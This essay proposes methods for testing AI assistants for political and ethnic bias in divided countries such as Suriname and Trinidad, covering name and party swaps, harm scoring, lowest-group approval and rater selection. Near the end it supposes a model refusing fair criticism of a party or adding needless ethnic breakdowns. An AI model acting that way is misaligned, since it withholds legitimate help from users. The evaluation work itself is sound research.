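*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an OpenAI study, used an early form of the user swap, replaying the same chat as if the user had a different name. More recent work suggests the swap is worth doing. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, were highly sensitive to the user's ethnicity, including when answering questions about politicised facts. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), changing one word in the user's profile, their race, changed what a model said about anarchism in Algeria.

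The party swap needs more than one text. Loi reports that GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument at 0.64 out of 1 when it came from College Republicans, but at 0.36 when the same words came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group. A civil-rights argument got about the same rating from either source (0.72 and 0.74). A tester who used only the civil-rights argument would have concluded that the source made no difference.

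Swapping the party's name still changes which people the text brings to mind. Testers can partly separate the two by using candidates who cross ethnic lines, as some real politicians in Trinidad do. In the invented country, the tester could ask for a short profile of each of four candidates with identical careers. These are possible ratings of how warm the profiles are, out of 10:

| Candidate's group | Standing for P | Standing for Q |
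|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 5 |

A standard test would compare an A candidate for P with a B candidate for Q and find a gap of 3 points, without showing its cause. The full table shows that the party accounts for 1 point and the candidate's ethnicity for 2, so the company would know that its problem is mainly ethnic prejudice. This method works for profiles of people but is less useful for an essay on a party's history, which has no candidate to change.

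With more than two parties, the tester can test each party in turn and report the gap between the best-served and the worst-served. In German tests, Peters and colleagues found average gaps of 4.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.9 for Qwen3.6 Flash. The Dutch gaps were generally smaller. The gaps were small when the models had clear evidence of a party's position and largest when the evidence was missing, vague or contradictory. A Surinamese test should therefore include questions where there is little clear evidence of the parties' positions, because an assistant there will often face them.

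Each swap also needs several wordings, since Amayuelas and colleagues found that wording affected answers far more than language did. With 50 questions and ten wordings of each, a test would need 500 prompts for the standard version, 500 for the other party, 500 each for users who say they belong to A or B, and 500 for a second language. A company can produce those 2,500 answers cheaply. An AI grader could read all of them, and people could read a sample.

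### Count the claims that move from party to people

Swaps compare answers, so they can miss a fault that every answer shares. To find criticism of a party that becomes a slur on an ethnic group, a grader can list every claim an answer makes about a party's conduct and mark those it extends to the group. For example, "The minister gave the contract to a party donor" is only about the minister's conduct, while "They look after their own" may be about the whole group.

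The nearest precedent is *Poli-Bias* (2026), which studies international conflicts. One of its measures compares how models assign responsibility, for example whether they write that one side's forces "committed" violations but that the other side's violations "occurred". The method compares countries, so it would need changes before it could track a claim that starts out about a party and ends up about an ethnic group.

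Suppose a model's answers contain 1,000 claims about the conduct of P and Q, and the grader finds that 12 of them, or 1.2%, blame an ethnic group. If six blame A and six blame B, the model is even-handed, but it has still insulted each group six times. The report should give the total as well as the split.

An AI grader may miss coded phrases. Testers can show human readers from each group a sentence such as "The government rewards its supporters" and ask whether they think it is meant to blame named officials, the party, its voters or an ethnic group. If most readers choose the ethnic group, the grader should treat the phrase as a reference to that group. Companies could keep a list of these phrases for each country, although their meaning would still depend on context.

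Testers can also check whether a model exaggerates ethnic voting. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) compares the votes a model predicts for American racial and ethnic groups with the votes their members reported. In the invented country, 85% of A votes for P. A model that predicts 98% treats a strong pattern as a rule, and will probably describe badly the A voters who don't support P.

### Score harm as well as symmetry

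A test should score each pair of answers for symmetry and, separately, each answer for harm. Two equally frightening speeches would then do well on symmetry and fail on harm. An assistant that declined to write either would pass on harm, and the refusals should not count against it. Fisher and colleagues treated refusal as the right response to highly harmful political requests in their experiment.

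The harm score needs several levels. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their scores ignore severity, so a small unsupported detail can count the same as an invented main argument. In a divided country, a clumsy phrase about "the Indian vote" is less serious than a false report that one group is arming itself. Averaging the two would hide the false report among many harmless answers, so companies should publish the number of severe cases separately.

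Harm scores require somebody to decide what counts as harmful, which brings back disagreement that symmetry tests partly avoid. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) found low agreement between demographic groups when they judged whether AI content was safe. A panel drawn from one community could easily miss content that another finds threatening.

### Report the group that approves least

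Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer by how people on opposing sides judge it. They first rule out any answer that could win more approval from one side without losing any from the other. From the rest, they choose the one with the most equal approval. In the United States, 7,434 people rated answers on 20 disputed issues, including abortion and gun control.

The most successful format gave each side a short paragraph of equal length. On a scale from 0 to 1, conservatives rated these answers 0.68 on average and liberals 0.69. Answers that argued only for the rater's own side got about 0.75, so balance lowered ratings only slightly on average. The drop was larger on some issues, and on abortion the conservative side's approval fell by 26%. The issues were mostly about policy. People may rate balanced answers lower when the answers concern their own ethnic group, and nobody has yet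 run this experiment in the five countries.

The definition also works for more than two groups, which makes it useful for Suriname. Suppose raters from groups A, B and C, which make up 45%, 35% and 20% of the population, judge answers from three assistants. The figures are the percentage of answers each group approves.

| Assistant | A | B | C | Plain mean | Mean weighted by population | Lowest |
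|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 90% | 55% | 80% | 85.25% | 55% |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 75% | 78.3% | 79% | 75% |
| Third | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The first assistant has the highest mean approval, and weighting the groups by population raises its score further because C is small. Yet members of C reject almost half its answers. Comparing the assistants by their lowest group score takes this into account, and the second assistant does better on that measure because it has slightly less approval from A and B but much more from C.

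The lowest score can mislead too. Without the second assistant, ranking by lowest score would put the third above the first. Compared with the first, the third has 5 percentage points more approval from C, but 35 fewer from A and 30 fewer from B. Few people would call that an improvement. Companies should therefore publish the mean, the lowest score and each group's result.

Developers could also use the lowest score in training. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a model to maximise the satisfaction of its least satisfied group, an egalitarian rule from social choice theory. This is riskier than using the score in a test, because a model that learns to please every group may leave out facts that one group dislikes, such as the rigging of an election. Stray and colleagues expect raters to object to misleading answers, but leave testing this to future research. Until it is tested, an answer should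 have to pass a separate accuracy check before its approval counts.

### Can small countries afford this?

The ratings would cost more than the swaps. A tester needs roughly 380 independent ratings to measure a group's approval to within about 5 percentage points when the true figure is near 55%. Suriname has five groups that each make up more than a tenth of the population, so one set of scores would need about 1,900 ratings, or 190 people rating ten answers each. In practice it would take more people, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. The expense would still be modest for a large AI company, though not for a Surinamese university working alone.

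Small samples also make the lowest score look worse than it should. If three groups all truly approve of 80% of answers and each provides 100 ratings, the lowest score will average about 77% by chance alone. With seven groups, it will average about 75%. A company comparing Suriname's lowest score with Trinidad's should allow for this.

Simulated raters would be much cheaper than human ones, and Stray and colleagues suggest that researchers could develop them and check them against real survey results. But *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that AI models standing in for survey respondents understated or even reversed differences in attitudes between groups, most sharply between religious and ethnic groups. Simulated ratings could therefore indicate that A, B and C all approve of an answer when C does not. Companies could save money more safely by using AI graders to find doubtful answers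 and paying people to judge only those.

### Would group scores harden the groups?

A company that recruits raters as Hindustanis or Creoles and publishes a score for each group tells people that these categories matter in politics. It may also force people of mixed ancestry to choose one. This concern is a version of the main objection to power-sharing, and it has some merit.

Raters should be able to describe themselves in their own words, choose several groups or choose none. Testers can also sort the same ratings by each rater's position on the issue, as Stray and colleagues do. This usually works better for a question about school funding. Sorting by ethnicity is more useful for answers that might insult or frighten a group. If the two methods give similar results, the company has little reason to publish ethnic scores for that topic.

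These categories are a way to find faults in the assistant's answers, and the assistant should never treat them as a list of opinions to represent. A doctor might similarly compare a drug's side effects in men and women without assuming that every patient is typical of their sex.

Judging the assistant by the lowest score from any group also gives each group something like a veto. Party organisers might tell raters from their community to reject every answer until the assistant treats the party more favourably. The company should therefore respond to a low score by reading the raters' reasons and checking the facts before it decides whether to change the model.

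### Who chooses the raters?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when a company trains a model on pooled ratings from unrepresentative contractors, it adopts a hidden rule for combining people's preferences. Reporting scores by group makes that rule visible, but someone still has to choose the raters. If the UNC nominated the Indo-Trinidadian raters, the company would learn the party's views rather than those of Indo-Trinidadians in general.

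A better method is to select raters at random within each ethnic group and check that the sample includes different regions, ages and voting choices. It should include people who voted against their group's usual party and people who did not vote. The company should pay for the work, but an independent university or polling firm could recruit the raters and publish its method. In a small country even these organisations may have political ties, so using two would at least let outsiders compare results.

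### What if the government wants a say?

Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that lists a model's biases separately for each country and language. They warn that a government could abuse the label by requiring it to measure how much the model supports the current leader. Civil society groups would be more independent, but they have little money and usually cannot force a company to cooperate.

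Officials could reasonably comment on a draft list of questions, as anyone else could, but they should not choose the raters or see individual ratings. Raters may need legal protection, and a company should take legal advice before it asks Malaysians to judge answers about Article 153.

Disclosure would also make pressure easier to see. OpenAI promises in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) to disclose any information added to a localised ChatGPT, as well as anything omitted for legal reasons. Disclosing additions matters in an election, when a government may prefer to add its own statement rather than delete someone else's.

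### The case for one simple global rule

A company could reject all of this and keep a single instruction to treat political views fairly. People can understand such a rule, and outsiders can check it without learning the history of Suriname. It also protects users from governments that want a friendlier local standard, because a company that makes an exception for Guyana will find it harder to refuse a ruling party elsewhere that says its country needs one too. OpenAI takes this position, allowing localisation to change ChatGPT's language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts.

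This is a good argument against separate rulebooks for each country, but it does not apply to the clause above, which names no country and would do no harm where parties do not follow ethnic lines. An American assistant should not blame an ethnic group for a party's conduct either. Only the test questions, the raters and the lists of loaded phrases need to be local.

A longer rule gives a model more to misapply. The model might add an ethnic breakdown to an answer about bus fares, or decline to make a fair criticism of a party because most of its voters share an ancestry. If testing showed that these mistakes outnumbered the ones the clause prevented, a company could shorten the clause to two sentences telling the model to say who did what and never to treat a party's conduct as the conduct of a people. These instructions are simple enough to apply everywhere, and they address the harm that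 a test of party balance is most likely to miss.
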